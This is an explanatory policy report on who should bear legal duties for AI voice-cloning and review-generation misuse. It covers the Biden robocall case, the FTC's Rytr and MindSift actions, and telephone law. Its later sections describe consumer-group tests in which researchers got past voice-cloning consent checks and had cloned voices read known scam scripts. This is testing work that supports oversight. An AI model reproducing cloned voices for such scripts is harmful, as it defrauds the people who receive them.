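# Allocating duties for AI misuse among developers, resellers, users, carriers and platforms

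## The parties in the chain and the duties the law can give them

When someone uses artificial intelligence (AI) to defraud people or impersonate someone, other parties have usually made it possible, often without knowing. One company built the tool that produced the fake voice or picture, another may have resold access to it, and a telephone company or a website delivered the result to the victim. The allocation of duties for AI misuse is the legal and political question of which of these parties should have to take steps against such acts, and which should pay when those steps fail. A party can have one of these duties without the other. For example, a rule may require a telephone company to check its customers but leave the whole loss with the fraudster or the victim.

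The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put losses to impostor scams at $3.5 billion for 2025. In these scams a criminal poses as a bank, a government office, a relative or someone else the victim trusts. The total does not show how many of the scams used AI, because it counts losses to a caller who clones a grandson's voice together with losses to one who merely claims to be the grandson on a bad line.

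One of the best-documented cases of voice cloning over the telephone cost its recipients no money, so that total would not include it.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded message. The voice sounded like President Joe Biden's, but he had not recorded the message. It urged voters to "save your vote for the November election" and warned that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

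Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the call. The presidential campaign of Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, was paying Kramer at the time, according to CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine*. Kramer has said that the campaign knew nothing of the plan and that he wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

The fullest account of what Kramer did is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, which reconstructed the scheme using emails, text messages and subpoenas. On the Saturday morning, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance experienced with AI tools. The acquaintance ran it through software on the website of ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices, and sent back two versions little more than an hour later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance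 $150. The FCC withheld the man's name, but TechSpot identified him as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who said that the job took about 20 minutes and cost $1, and that he believed Biden's campaign had approved it. Kramer has supported part of this account, saying that the person who made the recording did not know how Kramer would use it.

Kramer also needed a telephone number to show on the voters' screens. Displaying a false one is called spoofing. Kramer chose the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. Kramer found the number in federal election filings and later told investigators that people are more likely to pick up when the number is local.

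The recording, the false number and a list of likely Democratic voters then went to Voice Broadcasting, a firm that runs calling campaigns for clients. The firm proposed one change and, with Kramer's agreement, added a closing sentence in a different voice that gave listeners Sullivan's number for opting out of future calls. By 7:12 that evening, it had placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Sullivan was at dinner when strangers began to call her back. She spent the rest of the night and all of the next day trying to correct the message.

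Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the public telephone network. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo's records show 3,978 of them. The rest may have entered through another company or never connected, though the voters who later sued put Lingo's share at 13,235. Lingo gave the calls the top grade of attestation, the digital signature a telephone company uses to vouch for a caller's number, although it had not itself checked that the caller had any right to use Sullivan's number. The companies further down the line delivered the calls, and the FCC judged that the signature had made those companies less likely to block them or flag them as suspicious.

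An industry group traced the call to Lingo, although Kramer had told Carpenter that nobody could trace it because the number was false. The group specialises in traceback, which means following a suspect call from one telephone company to the next until it reaches the source. Lingo named Life, and Life named Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. Life's answer to the FCC is dated 7 February, seventeen days after the calls and more than two weeks before Carpenter told his story to NBC News and Kramer admitted responsibility.

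### What each party paid or suffered

Kramer faces the largest penalty. The FCC proposed a $6 million fine in May 2024, received no substantive reply, and imposed the full amount that September. It started with $1,000 per call, doubled that because the conduct was deliberate and egregious, and multiplied the result by the 3,000 calls its staff had verified. The law allowed up to $14,067 per call.

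The criminal case went the other way. New Hampshire had charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of everything that came before it, as reported by Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. (Kramer's own tally is 22 acquittals, so some of the 26 charges had presumably fallen away by then.)

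Meanwhile, three voters and two branches of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, had sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo in federal court. Kramer never appeared, so he conceded the facts in the complaint and the court could give judgment by default. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge calculated that Kramer owed each voter $500 under the federal statute on automated calls and $2,000 under two state election laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. Kramer's acquittal did not bar these claims, because they rested on different statutes and a civil claim needs only a preponderance of the evidence.

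The district judge, Steven McAuliffe, accepted the recommendation in November 2025, The Laconia Daily Sun reported. Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That refusal, from December 2025, is the latest public information on payment. The FCC cannot seize the money itself, but it may refer an unpaid fine to the Department of Justice for collection.

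Lingo settled with the FCC, agreeing to a $1 million civil penalty, half what the FCC had first proposed, and a compliance plan with a senior manager in charge. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024), Lingo admitted only the facts about how it had graded the calls, and only for the FCC's purposes. The voters and the League later agreed to drop their claims against Lingo.

After failing to have the suit dismissed, Voice Broadcasting and Life accepted the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025), an agreed order that a court can enforce. They pay no damages, and each side bears its own legal costs. The judgment requires a staff member to listen to the recording before any campaign goes out. Clients must sign a statement for every number they want to display, and software must check that the client using a number is the one who signed for it. If a reviewer finds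 spoofing or intimidation, the firms must cancel the contract without a refund, refuse the client's future business and alert the authorities. If Voice Broadcasting had followed these rules in January 2024, someone would have had to approve a recording in the president's voice telling people not to vote, sent under a local politician's telephone number.

The FCC, the state and the voters took no action against ElevenLabs, whose tool made the voice, or against Carpenter, who became a witness. The only consequence TechSpot reports for Carpenter is that ElevenLabs closed his account. The companies that delivered the calls to voters' homes were not targets either, and in its complaint about the false signature, the FCC treats them more as parties whom Lingo misled.

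The three voters who sued had all recognised the fake and voted anyway, so the calling firms argued that they had suffered no injury. Judge McAuliffe disagreed in *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), holding that a clumsy and unsuccessful attempt at intimidation is still an attempt, and that an unlawful automated call is itself an intrusion. Everyone else who received the message also has a right not to be called that way, but they have received no award. Nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the call.

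The Kramer case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. Kramer ignored the FCC and the civil court, and the three companies settled. The magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act the League relied on. McAuliffe's ruling on the calling firms found only that the claims against them were plausible enough to proceed. The criminal trial was the only proceeding in which both sides contested the evidence through to a verdict, and Kramer won.

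### Who counts as what

ElevenLabs was the developer in this chain, meaning the organisation that trains a model or builds the tool that generates the content. Carpenter used its software directly, but users often go through a reseller, a firm that buys access to a model and sells it on, often inside its own product. The developer may then never deal with the user. Firms also resell access to the telephone network. Life bought connections from Lingo, and Voice Broadcasting sold calling campaigns that ran on Life's equipment, so Life and Voice Broadcasting were both resellers, although neither had anything to do with the AI.

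A user is the person or organisation that makes the content and decides what it is for. Usually one person does both, but here Carpenter made the content and Kramer decided its purpose. A law covering whoever operated the tool would have applied to Carpenter, who by his own account thought the campaign had approved the job, while one covering whoever chose the purpose would have applied to Kramer, whom ElevenLabs had no obvious way of knowing about.

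A carrier, which the FCC calls a voice service provider, is a company that originates, relays or delivers telephone calls. Lingo was the originating carrier, the first in the path and so the closest to the caller. The carriers after it received only a call that Lingo had already vouched for.

The chain had no platform, meaning an online service that hosts or shows content supplied by others, such as a social network or a video site. If Kramer had posted the recording online instead of sending it by phone, a platform would have taken roughly the carriers' place. Judges in telephone cases use "calling platform" for dialling services like Voice Broadcasting's, but this report classes firms that offer them as resellers.

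### Four legal tools

The FCC pursued Lingo for breaking a preventive duty, a rule that requires set precautions and that a regulator can enforce whether or not harm follows. US carriers must authenticate the caller ID on calls they originate, and Lingo signed calls with a grade they did not qualify for. Putting the same signature on a dentist's appointment reminder with a false number would have broken the same rule. Preventive duties appeal to regulators because a regulator need not prove what the carrier knew about the message or what the message did to anyone. The penalty, however, goes to the government, not to the people who answered the phone.

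Such a duty also depends on someone specifying the precautions. CyberScoop reported that FCC commissioner Nathan Simington agreed to the proposed fine but complained that "Lingo probably complied with industry standards" and that the FCC was making up new standards while punishing a company for missing them. His complaint has some merit, because Lingo had relied on Life's written promise to vet its own customers and on sixteen years of traffic from Life, and the FCC had never spelled out what further check it wanted. The agreed order against the calling firms avoids this objection because it lists the required steps.

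Kramer's fine, by contrast, rests on liability for his own conduct. The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 forbids anyone to knowingly cause false caller ID to appear with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC therefore had to establish Kramer's state of mind, which it did largely from his own words, including his remark to interviewers that he does nothing by accident. It did not have to show that any voter believed the message, because liability under the Act depends on the caller's intent, not the result.

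AI played only a small part in the FCC's charges. As Inside Global Tech (2024) pointed out, the agency accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of breaking the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice. The FCC confirmed that cloned voices count as artificial only on 8 February 2024, eighteen days after the calls went out. Its case against Kramer rested on the false telephone number. The fake Biden voice helped to show intent and to justify a heavier penalty, but a human impressionist reading the same script over the same false number would have broken the same law. The charge would have failed if the calls had displayed a genuine number, even with the cloned voice.

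Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong committed by someone else. The voters had to rely on it even against Kramer, because he had not placed the calls himself. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act makes it unlawful to "initiate" certain calls, which ordinarily means taking the steps that physically place them. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire held Kramer liable under agency law, which provides that a person who engages others to do something can be liable for what they do on his behalf. Voice Broadcasting and Life were Kramer's agents, so he was liable for their calls.

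Most proposals about AI misuse would extend responsibility from the wrongdoer to the firms that supplied the means. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire also considered whether suppliers could be responsible. Judge McAuliffe assumed that the calling firms had not initiated the calls in the ordinary sense, but he kept them in the case because the FCC has long held that a firm can be so involved in placing a call that the law treats it as the initiator. Relevant facts include whether the firm deliberately helps clients spoof numbers and whether it knowingly lets them use its service for unlawful ends. The firms said they had not known what was in the message, but Voice Broadcasting had proposed the opt-out sentence, which it could hardly have done without some idea of what the recording already contained.

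Under this theory, the law treats a supplier who knows enough and does enough as having made the call itself, rather than as a bystander to Kramer's wrong. The supplier is then liable for its own conduct. A plaintiff must prove the supplier's own knowledge and involvement, whereas a claim based on agency requires proof of the supplier's relationship with the wrongdoer.

A safe harbour protects a party from legal liability, sometimes on condition that the party takes stated steps. The FCC created a small one in the New Hampshire case on 6 February 2024, the day it ordered Lingo to stop carrying the traffic. It notified every voice service provider in the United States that, if Lingo had not effectively dealt with its illegal robocalls within 48 hours, they could block all calls from Lingo, or refuse its traffic altogether, without liability under the Communications Act or the FCC's rules.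 The notice did not require carriers to block anything, but it removed the risk of that liability for the lawful calls they would inevitably stop by cutting off another company's traffic.

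## The case for holding only the user responsible

Steve Kramer chose the message, the voice, the false number and the voters who would hear it. Many officials and lawyers think only people like him should be held responsible for AI misuse. In their view, the user decides to commit the wrong, while most uses of a general-purpose tool are lawful. Penalizing the toolmaker for what a few customers might do therefore mostly hurts honest customers, who lose the product or pay more for it, and discourages companies from building new tools.

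Ferguson (2024), now chairman of the FTC, gave the fullest statement of this position while he was in the minority there. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, he argued that the law should punish people who lie and steal with generative AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment". Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, reached a similar conclusion after the Supreme Court cleared an internet provider of liability for its subscribers' music piracy. Lyons worries that a company facing massive damages for its customers' misconduct may never offer a useful product.

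In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to write part of this view into law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would bar states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. States could still enforce general laws against fraud, including against developers, and Congress would add to existing police efforts against AI impersonation scams. The law firm Proskauer reads the proposal as breaking the chain of liability between model maker and user without giving the model maker full immunity, and considers its exact limits unclear.

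Suppose a state required voice-cloning companies to check that a speaker had agreed to the cloning. A fine for skipping the check could penalize the company's own conduct, which the framework might allow, or the fraud that followed, which it would not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* asks more generally when a duty about design becomes liability for someone else's acts.

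Few people who hold this view would excuse a supplier that knowingly joins in a fraud. Ferguson accepts that such a supplier breaks the law. The dispute is about suppliers that sell a useful product to anyone, including some buyers who turn out to be criminals.

### The Rytr order

Rytr sells an AI writing service with 43 templates for text such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One template, "Testimonial & Review", turned a few keywords into a product review, and subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews. In September 2024 the FTC's previous majority accused the company of breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted one would almost certainly be posting a falsehood. Rytr had already agreed to settle when the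 FTC announced the case. The agency approved the final order that December. According to Inside Privacy, the order barred Rytr for 20 years from selling a review generator.

The FTC, by then under Ferguson, cancelled the Rytr order after a year, in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* of 22 December 2025. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the agency to look for past orders that unduly burden AI innovation, and the commissioners concluded that Rytr had not broken the law.

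The main charge against Rytr had rested on the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, under which a firm breaks consumer law by giving others the means to deceive. Ferguson traces the doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold clothing falsely labelled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, since the shops knew the labels were false. The Court held it liable anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers.

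The FTC described at least three situations in which the doctrine may apply and found that its own complaint fitted none of them:

- **A supplier provides deceptive marketing material, which a seller then uses on consumers.** In one older case, a manufacturer gave retailers a misleading list price to repeat to shoppers. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr wrote any such material, only that customers might have used its tool to do so.
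- **The product is inherently deceptive.** Ferguson's examples include mislabelled art and the punchboards that manufacturers once made for shops to run illegal lotteries. Rytr's template had an honest use, which the original complaint acknowledged: a customer could generate a first draft and edit it.
- **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.** The model here is a 1963 case in which a clockmaker licensed its famous name, knew that the licensee was using it to pass off other clocks, and did nothing. The FTC had shown that some Rytr users generated huge numbers of reviews, but had not alleged that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone used them unlawfully, or even published them.

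The finding on knowledge is the most debatable of these. According to the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024), the complaint listed 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. An honest customer is unlikely to have 10,000 products to review. Holyoak, who opposed the case, conceded in a footnote that several of the high-volume examples seemed likely to have been fake if anyone used them. The commissioners evidently want more than a suspicious pattern in a company's records, but they did not say what would be enough.

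In his best-known argument, Ferguson compared Rytr's tool with pencils, paper, printers and typewriters, any of which someone could use to write a false advertisement. He argued that if a possible unlawful use made a product illegal, the makers of all these things would be breaking the law. He also relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Betamax video recorders, which let Sony keep selling them, even though they could copy television programmes illegally, because they also had substantial lawful uses.

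The comparison is a good answer to the claim that a review generator is deceptive by nature, but it is less useful for judging what the supplier knew. A pencil maker never learns what its customers write, while Rytr's customers wrote through Rytr's website, and the company had records of how much they produced. Ferguson's list does include professional printers and sellers of advertising space, who often see the content they handle. But for them, as for Rytr, he would ask whether the supplier knew or had reason to know what the customer was doing.

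Ferguson also objected on free-speech grounds. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the tools people use to speak, and he warned that the theory against Rytr would let the FTC ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it.

### The separate test for unfairness

The FTC had also accused Rytr of an unfair practice, a charge that does not require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In the 2025 order, the commissioners found that the complaint failed both the injury and benefits parts of this test.

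On injury, they again pointed out that the FTC had not identified a single published review. The agency did not strictly need a victim, because the test covers likely harm. But those 24 subscribers alone had produced at least 240,000 drafts, and reviews are public by nature. Investigators with the drafts could have searched for matching text online, so it is fair to count the lack of even one example against the original case.

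The original complaint alleged that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Holyoak replied that saving people time is a benefit, and that honest reviews also help other shoppers. She gave the example of a customer reviewing dog shampoo who doesn't think about shedding until the draft mentions it. The customer remembers that the dog has been shedding more, corrects the draft, and posts a more useful and less flattering review. She also noted that Rytr offered up to three versions of each draft, which would be odd if it expected customers to post them unread.

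The argument about innovation has weaker support. The FTC criticised the original complaint for asserting, without empirical or even qualitative evidence, that the tool had no real benefits. But it offered no evidence that the settlement had slowed innovation, beyond quoting Ferguson's warning about strangling a technology "in its cradle". Rytr had already withdrawn the review template before the case became public, and the ban did not cover its other 42 templates. The larger fear is about companies that were never charged. SIIA, a software industry association, warned in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024) of a chilling effect on the entire AI industry. Holyoak likewise pointed out that companies track settlements and change their behaviour to avoid becoming the next target. Such an effect is plausible, but nobody in the dispute measured it.

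No court has ruled on the FTC's settlement with Rytr or on its reversal. Holyoak objected in 2024 that the FTC was using a settlement to advance a theory that judges would probably reject. Rytr also agreed to the reversal, and nobody argued against it. A future commission could change course again. The Frankfurt Kurnit law firm's note *No More Rytr’s Block* counts more reopened FTC orders in 2025 than in any earlier year and concludes that companies can rely less on settled cases than before.

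The FTC has applied the same standard of knowledge to impersonation. In 2024 it adopted a rule against impersonating a business or a government body. An early draft also covered anyone who supplied the means, but, as Ferguson recounts, commenters warned that this would impose strict liability on unwitting suppliers. The FTC dropped that clause and proposed a narrower one for suppliers who "knew or had reason to know" that a customer would use their goods or services for impersonation. To hold ElevenLabs responsible under the narrower clause for a fake message from a government office, the FTC would have to show what the company knew about the particular customer, and even Paul Carpenter claimed not to know what Kramer was planning.

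### What suppliers can still be liable for

Five months after clearing Rytr, the FTC used the doctrine against two other suppliers. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works had developed Active Listening, a marketing service that Cox Media Group (CMG) resold to small businesses under its own name. The sales pitch was that AI would listen to people's conversations through their phones and other smart devices, work out who was about to buy something, and show those people local ads.

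None of this was true, according to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC*. The service used no voice data. The companies bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and only a fraction of the people listed lived near the business paying to reach them.

The FTC charged all three companies with deceiving customers. It added a second count against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, for giving CMG the means to deceive. The two firms had written marketing copy for CMG, suggested that it ask clients "Where do you want us to listen?", and ghostwritten replies to customers who had doubts. Under settlements announced in May 2026, CMG pays $880,000 and its two suppliers pay $25,000 each, all of it to compensate CMG's customers. The orders became final on 26 August and last for 20 years, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

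DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) identifies this as apparently the first such count since the Rytr reversal and places it squarely within the traditional rule on deceptive marketing material. Gordon and Lawrence (2026), in *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*, conclude more broadly that a vendor who gives a partner the tools of deception can be liable. That is correct only if "tools" means the lies themselves. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works supplied false sentences for CMG to repeat. A company that sells voice-cloning software does nothing comparable unless it also supplies deceptive content, such as a ready-made script in the name of a bank.

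### The laws that apply to the caller

If the law mostly leaves toolmakers alone, it needs adequate rules for users. The two main federal laws for telephone calls are the Truth in Caller ID Act, which covers false numbers and was the basis of Kramer's fine, and the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), which covers voices. The TCPA forbids many calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has given prior express consent, regardless of the caller's motives.

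Congress passed the TCPA in 1991, long before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording. The FCC ruled unanimously in 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the TCPA, so callers who use them need prior consent unless there is an emergency or another exemption applies, as Troutman Pepper Locke explains.

The ruling has had less legal force since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that federal trial judges are not bound by the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA. Judges must now decide the best reading of the statute themselves, giving the agency's view only "appropriate respect". The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) notes that this applies to civil enforcement actions as well as private lawsuits, so a defendant could also challenge the FCC's interpretation when the government sues.

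Lawyers disagree about what this means for cloned voices. Troutman Pepper Locke expects challenges because it is arguable whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial". TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) says there is no viable argument that it isn't, since a voice that AI generates is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. TCPAWorld has the stronger argument, because the dictionary definition supports the FCC's reading without any need for technical expertise or deference.

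Other parts of the FCC's approach have fared worse in the appeal courts, in cases that were not about cloned voices:

- In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *Howard v. Republican National Committee* that the restriction applies only when a call begins with the recording, according to Backman and Taub (2026), in *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*.
- The Fifth Circuit, in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest*, rejected the FCC's long-standing requirement of written consent for telemarketing calls with a prerecorded or artificial voice. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* (2026) explains that the statute asks only for "prior express consent", so spoken consent will do.
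- In July the Seventh Circuit became the first federal appeal court to hold that text messages fall outside the section of the TCPA that lets people sue over breaches of the Do Not Call rules, as Foley & Lardner (2026) reported.

The Fifth Circuit's decision matters to telemarketers but hardly at all to fraud victims, because they have not consented in any form. The Ninth Circuit's decision could matter more to victims. If other courts follow it, a swindler might avoid this part of the TCPA by having a live accomplice open the call before switching to an artificial voice posing as the victim's grandson. The caller would still be committing fraud, but the victim would lose a claim that does not require proof of intent.

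*McLaughlin* may also shift responsibility back towards the user, because it lets judges reject the FCC's interpretation of the law. Voice Broadcasting and Life remained defendants in the New Hampshire case because of the FCC's broad view of who "initiates" a call, and Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to contest that view more often now.

### Prosecuting people who clone voices

Prosecutors usually rely on older, more general crimes. In November 2026 a federal judge in Florida sentenced David Sanchez to 47 months in prison for posing as the online streamer N3ON. According to the Justice Department's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026), Sanchez set up accounts that looked like N3ON's, played both the streamer and his representative, and signed agreements in N3ON's name. He then sent the organisers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated recording of N3ON's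 voice confirming that the streamer would promote it, and they transferred about $260,000. Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, neither of which is specific to AI.

A much larger case is pending in New York. In the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors accuse Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of defrauding companies around the world of $129 million. The department uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to Miller's *3 accused of using AI to impersonate CEOs in $129M fraud scheme* (2026), the men allegedly used deepfakes and voice cloning to pose as company executives and lawyers. Police arrested two of them in Spain and one in the United Kingdom between June and September 2026, and the United States is seeking their extradition. They have not been tried.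 Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' announcement did not name the tools the men allegedly used.

These cases support the user-only view up to a point. The government could bring both under existing law, and neither required proof that the software's maker did anything wrong. The New York case also shows that being abroad does not always protect a suspect, though Spain and the United Kingdom are among the easier countries to seek extradition from.

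### Finding users and making them pay

Opponents of the user-only view object that the threat of punishment does little to deter someone who is anonymous, abroad or broke. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when he cannot pay damages or a court cannot reach him. Kramer did not obviously fit any of these descriptions. The FCC identified him within three weeks, but he still refuses to pay its fine.

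The FCC has a poor record of collecting robocall fines. The telecoms trade site Commsrisk reviewed one of the agency's reports to Congress and found that the government had collected none since the beginning of 2022. Many cases never reach a final fine. In February 2022 the FCC proposed a $45 million penalty against an individual and two companies, and Commsrisk found no follow-up order. In 2023 the agency issued only three final orders for offences of this kind.

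Collection looks slightly better in an older count. In Compliance's *Report Says Most Robocall-Related Fines Are Not Being Paid* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that found $1.5 billion in penalties since 2004 for robocalls and Do Not Call violations, of which the government had collected about $121 million, or 8%. In the summary, the FCC imposes these penalties and the FTC collects them, which seems to confuse the two agencies, so the 8% figure is weak evidence of the FCC's own collection rate. The FTC has since reported collecting nearly $400 million from violators since the Do Not Call registry began, according to Orrick (2026). Some violators evidently do pay, but a telemarketing company with an office and a bank account is easier to pursue than a fraudster with a cloned voice and a false number.

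Few reliable figures exist on how often regulators refer cases to prosecutors. A 2019 law requires the FCC to tell Congress how many robocall crimes it refers to the Attorney General. In January 2025 Tom Walker, a former fraud investigator for AT&T and T-Mobile, filed a freedom of information request for documents showing the previous year's number and accused the agency of hiding its failings.

Supporters of the user-only view can reply that all this is an argument for better policing, and that if the government fails to collect fines from wrongdoers, it should fix that before fining companies that did nothing wrong. Part of the problem is that the FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to sue for unpaid fines. A bill described in PolicyRisk's *FCC Legal Enforcement Act* would let the FCC use its own lawyers if the Attorney General had not acted within 120 days. The bill would give priority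 to unpaid penalties above $25 million, so Kramer's $6 million penalty would not get priority. For calls from overseas, the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* lists a bill that would direct the FCC to set up a task force on unlawful robocalls.

The best evidence for this reply comes from a government campaign against scams that began in March 2026. By late November, the Justice Department (2026) had taken action in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants and had helped police in more than 10 countries raid call centres and compounds that targeted Americans. The FBI said it had seized nearly $17 billion as part of the campaign. These totals include scams that did not use AI, and seizing money does not in itself return it to victims. But the sum is nearly five times what Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025, which suggests that at least some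 of the criminals abroad have plenty of money, though their victims cannot reach it without the FBI's help.

The Justice Department's announcement cites a Gallup survey in which 10% of American adults, or more than 25 million people, said that they or someone in their household had experienced a scam in the past year. Eight hundred defendants could be responsible for many of those scams if they run large operations, but policing would still have to grow a great deal before an ordinary fraudster had much reason to expect arrest.

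The FTC, which cleared Rytr, pursues suppliers as well as callers over illegal robocalls. Complaints about these calls remain well below their 2017 peak, and Orrick reports that the agency credits its own enforcement, including cases against internet telephone providers, dialling platforms and suppliers of "soundboard" technology, which lets call-centre staff play recorded clips instead of speaking. The FTC is not an impartial judge of its own work, and people may complain less for other reasons, such as better call-blocking. Ferguson could also accept these cases wherever the supplier knew what its customers were doing.

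Better policing also depends on those companies, because an investigator trying to identify a caller has to ask someone who dealt with that caller. In New Hampshire, the FCC traced the calls to Kramer through Lingo and Life, each of which knew who its customer was.

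## The case for duties on developers of voice-cloning tools

ElevenLabs, like Lingo and Life, dealt directly with someone in the New Hampshire scheme, and it did so a day before the calls went out.

The main reason for putting duties on developers is that they can act earlier than carriers or the people who receive the calls. A company that hosts a voice-cloning tool decides what customers must do before it will copy a voice. Every sample and script passes through its servers. It earns money from the clones, and it can refuse a request before the customer has deceived anyone. A carrier encounters the cloned voice only once a call is under way, and the person who answers is frightened and has only a few minutes to work out whether the voice is real.

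Brookman made this case to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of Consumer Reports, the nonprofit product-testing organisation (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). He argued that most fraudsters use commercial AI tools, many of them free or cheap, rather than building their own. In his view, the companies behind those tools have too little incentive to stop them, because other people bear the losses and the fraudsters may be paying customers.

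Brookman thinks the FTC could already act under the unfairness test. His best precedent is Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques drawn on any bank account number without verifying that they controlled the account. In 2009 a court ordered the operation to stop permanently and made its owners give up their gains. Brookman says the violation was the failure to verify, so the case did not depend on what Qchex knew about any one customer.

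He would apply the unfairness test, which requires a company to take precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent, and more of them for a riskier product. He does not ask for developers to pay whenever a customer commits fraud. He finds general-purpose chatbots much harder to judge, because anticipating every abuse would be expensive and each restriction could block good uses nobody has thought of yet. A voice cloner does one thing, and its developer can list the obvious ways to abuse it.

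Brookman overreaches when he groups the voice-cloning companies his organisation tested with products "likely to be predominantly used for harm". Earlier in the same testimony he says that voice cloning has many legitimate uses, including audio editing, film dubbing and narration, and he gives no figures for legitimate or harmful use. His argument doesn't depend on the claim, because even if nearly all of a company's customers are honest, it may be unreasonable to skip a cheap check that would stop the rest.

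His claim that victims can hardly protect themselves is better supported. A Consumer Reports member with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence was deceived by a caller who sounded like a nephew and knew family details. The story does not establish that the caller used AI, and NBC Miami notes that there is little research on how often audio scams use it.

### Six products tested by Consumer Reports

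Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) examines six free or cheap products that took different approaches to misuse: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product, using publicly available audio.

The researchers easily cloned voices with four products, from ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which only asked them to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a particular phrase first. NBC Miami counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards because the researchers also got round Resemble AI's check. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

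The companies also collected little information about their users. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked only for a name, an email address or both. Those four charged nothing for a custom clone, while ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI charged $1.

Consumer Reports picked the six to show a range of practices, so the result does not mean that two thirds of the market lacks a technical check. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on companies' own accounts, and that some companies never replied. But even a small sample can show that a working consent check is possible in a cheap consumer product. Descript offered voice cloning for free and had a consent check that NBC Miami judged somewhat effective.

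Consumer Reports later delivered a petition from more than 75,000 people asking the FTC to hold voice-cloning companies accountable (*More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*).

### The complaint against Speechify

In July 2026 another consumer group, the Consumer Federation of America (CFA), asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, one of the six companies. Law students at UCLA prepared the CFA's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Speechify began as an aid for its founder's dyslexia. It now offers more than 1,000 synthetic voices in over 60 languages, and its Studio product can clone a voice from as little as five seconds of audio.

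The testers opened free and paid accounts and cloned two kinds of voice, a private person's and that of a public figure who had not licensed it. They then typed in scripts based on known scams: a parcel held up by an unpaid $1.45 fee, a tax official threatening criminal charges, a boss who needed gift cards, and an arrested grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. CFA says Speechify's voices read every script without warning or restriction. The testers also cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message.

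CFA alleges that anyone could open an account under any name with just an email address, and so commit fraud without leaving a trail to a real person. This overstates the lack of a trail, because by CFA's own account, making a clone required a paid Studio plan, starting at $19 a month. A payment normally leaves a record, though a stolen card would point to the wrong person.

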